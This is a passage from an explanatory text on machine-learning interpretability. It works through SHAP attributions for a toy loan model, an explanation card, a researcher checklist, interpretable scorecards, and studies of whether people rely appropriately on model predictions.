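We can check the bound on the loan model. Applicants with a low income have SHAP values for income of 21.25 or 13.75, depending on their payment record. These values lie 3.75 on either side of their average, so their variance is 3.75². The variance is the same for applicants with a good income, and for the SHAP values of the payment record at both of its values. With two features, the bound is 4 × 3.75² = 56.25.

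The theorem's additive model is g = 2.5 + 35a + 25b. It predicts 62.5 for our applicant instead of 70, and it is also off by 7.5 on the other three predictions, so its mean squared error is 7.5² = 56.25, which equals the bound. With more features, the bound will usually be much larger than the real error, so it is better to measure the additive model's error directly. The analyst should measure it on cases she did not use to fit that model, because a flexible curve fitted to 50 patients can look more accurate than it is.

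### A card for the loan example

A loan officer could receive this card for our applicant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which entries raised her predicted risk, and what would have got her the loan? |
| Decision | Predicted risk of 70%; refused because the limit is 40% |
| Attribution | Low income +21.25, missed payment +16.25, in percentage points |
| Method and background | Interventional SHAP, computed exactly; all four kinds of applicant, equally common; base value 32.5% |
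| Changes tested | Good income: 20%, approved. No missed payment: 30%, approved |
| Region of stability | With a good income, approved with or without a missed payment; with no missed payment, approved at either income |
| Envelope | A good income would lower the prediction by 27.5 to 50 points; no missed payment would lower it by 17.5 to 40 |
| Additivity | The additive model above misses every prediction by 7.5 points, so do not subtract SHAP values |
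| Does not follow | That her record is correct, that she would default, that fixing either problem would make her more likely to repay, or that a later version of the model would approve her |

The row of tested changes is more useful here than the envelope row. Her predicted risk has to fall by 30 points to reach the 40% limit. The envelope for income allows a fall of anywhere from 27.5 to 50 points, so it can't show whether she would reach the limit, but a single query can. An envelope is more helpful to someone who wants to know how a feature affects a whole group of applicants.

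The applicant needs only the decision, the tested changes, the region of stability and the last row. Her version should also define "missed payment".

### A checklist for researchers

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. The items fall into three groups:

- The question: the model and the output it explains; what counts as a feature, and any scaling, clipping or smoothing before display; and the baseline or background.
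- The method: how it treats absent features; its path or sampling design; the mathematical properties it satisfies; and its approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty.
- The evidence: the result of a randomisation test; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known failures that could affect this study.

Compared with an explanation card, the checklist adds what another researcher needs to reproduce the attribution and judge its technical quality. Its requirement to report display choices is especially useful. For instance, taking absolute values hides whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and a reader can't tell from the chart that this was done.

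In one example, Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 features in a single paragraph. They name the output (the probability of default) and the background (1,000 training cases), and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. They also claim that there is no sampling error because TreeSHAP computes the values exactly, but the values are exact only for those 1,000 cases, and another 1,000 would give slightly different values. Finally, they report a faithfulness score of 0.012 without indicating whether that is good.

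A study could complete all ten items on the checklist and still mislead a loan applicant, because the items don't cover what decision the reader has to make, what the model predicts for changed inputs, or whether users understand the display. The checklist suits a paper or a technical file, but the people who receive the chart still need something like a card.

### Models that people can read

Another option is to use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin urged developers to do this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models.

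The main objection is that accuracy may fall. The size of the loss depends on the data, and the bank can measure it by training both kinds of model and comparing them on new cases. It should compare the decisions as well as the predictions. If the bank replaced the loan model with the additive scorecard 2.5 + 35a + 25b, the four kinds of applicant would get predictions of 2.5, 27.5, 37.5 and 62.5. With a 40% limit, all four decisions would stay the same.

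The scorecard could still do harm if the bank also used predicted risk to set interest rates. If the original predictions are accurate, the bank would charge people with a low income and no missed payment for a risk of 37.5% when their real risk is 30%. But a readable model doesn't have to be additive. The original loan model has only four possible outputs, so the bank could print them all in a table that shows the interaction. Such tables soon become impractical, because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows.

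The applicant can work out her own score from a short scorecard and see what would change it. She still can't tell from the scorecard whether her record is correct or whether a missed payment causes default. The scorecard's weights, like SHAP values, can change after retraining if features are strongly correlated.

### Reliability in similar past cases

Someone deciding whether to follow a prediction may care less about its reasons than about how often the model has been right in similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of information on 272 American adults. Participants saw facts about 40 Californians, such as their age, education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000. They learned the right answer after every judgment. A random forest, which was right about 32 of the 40, helped four of the five groups.

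Behzad and colleagues produced the information on similar cases by training a decision tree to predict where the forest made mistakes. Each leaf of the tree groups similar people, and participants saw the forest's accuracy for the relevant group. In half the cases where the forest was wrong, this figure was below its overall accuracy of 80%, which was a useful warning, and in the other half it was misleadingly high. The researchers arranged the forest's confidence scores in the same way.

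| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right predictions | Odds of following wrong predictions, with a warning | Odds of following wrong predictions, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
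| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

The odds are relative to the group that saw only the prediction. Participants who saw information on similar cases sensibly followed the model more when the figure was high and less when it was low. But this also made them more likely to accept a mistake when the figure was misleadingly high. Over all eight mistakes, they followed the model about as often as the group that saw only the prediction, so their higher score came mainly from accepting more correct predictions.

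*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad and two others, 2026) discusses a study of 272 people that is almost certainly this one. According to the abstract, information on similar cases was especially valuable when the model was wrong but confident, but the table doesn't support that. In those cases, people given this information had nearly twice the odds of following the model's mistake as people given only the prediction. They did better only than people who saw confidence scores, and that difference was not significant. People who saw confidence scores also had a slightly higher average score.

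Wang is right that stating overall accuracy did not detectably improve people's scores. The gains from the other two kinds of information were small, about one more correct answer in 40 than the forest alone would have got. They were significant compared with the group that had no model, but the researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it randomly. Wang draws lessons for doctors, but the participants were lay people guessing incomes. No group saw a feature attribution, so the study can't show whether reliability information works better than SHAP.

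A related approach is to tell people directly where a model tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that such descriptions made people more accurate at judging reviews and identifying birds, because people overrode the model more often where it was known to fail and relied on it more elsewhere. The descriptions didn't help on a task where people were already about 90% accurate and noticed the model's errors on their own. Developers also have to find the failures before they can describe them.

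All such information depends on having enough past cases with known outcomes. If a model was right in 80% of 40 similar cases, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Lenders have a more serious problem, because they have no repayment records for the people they refused. The bank could report its reliability for applicants it approves, but not for a refused applicant like ours.
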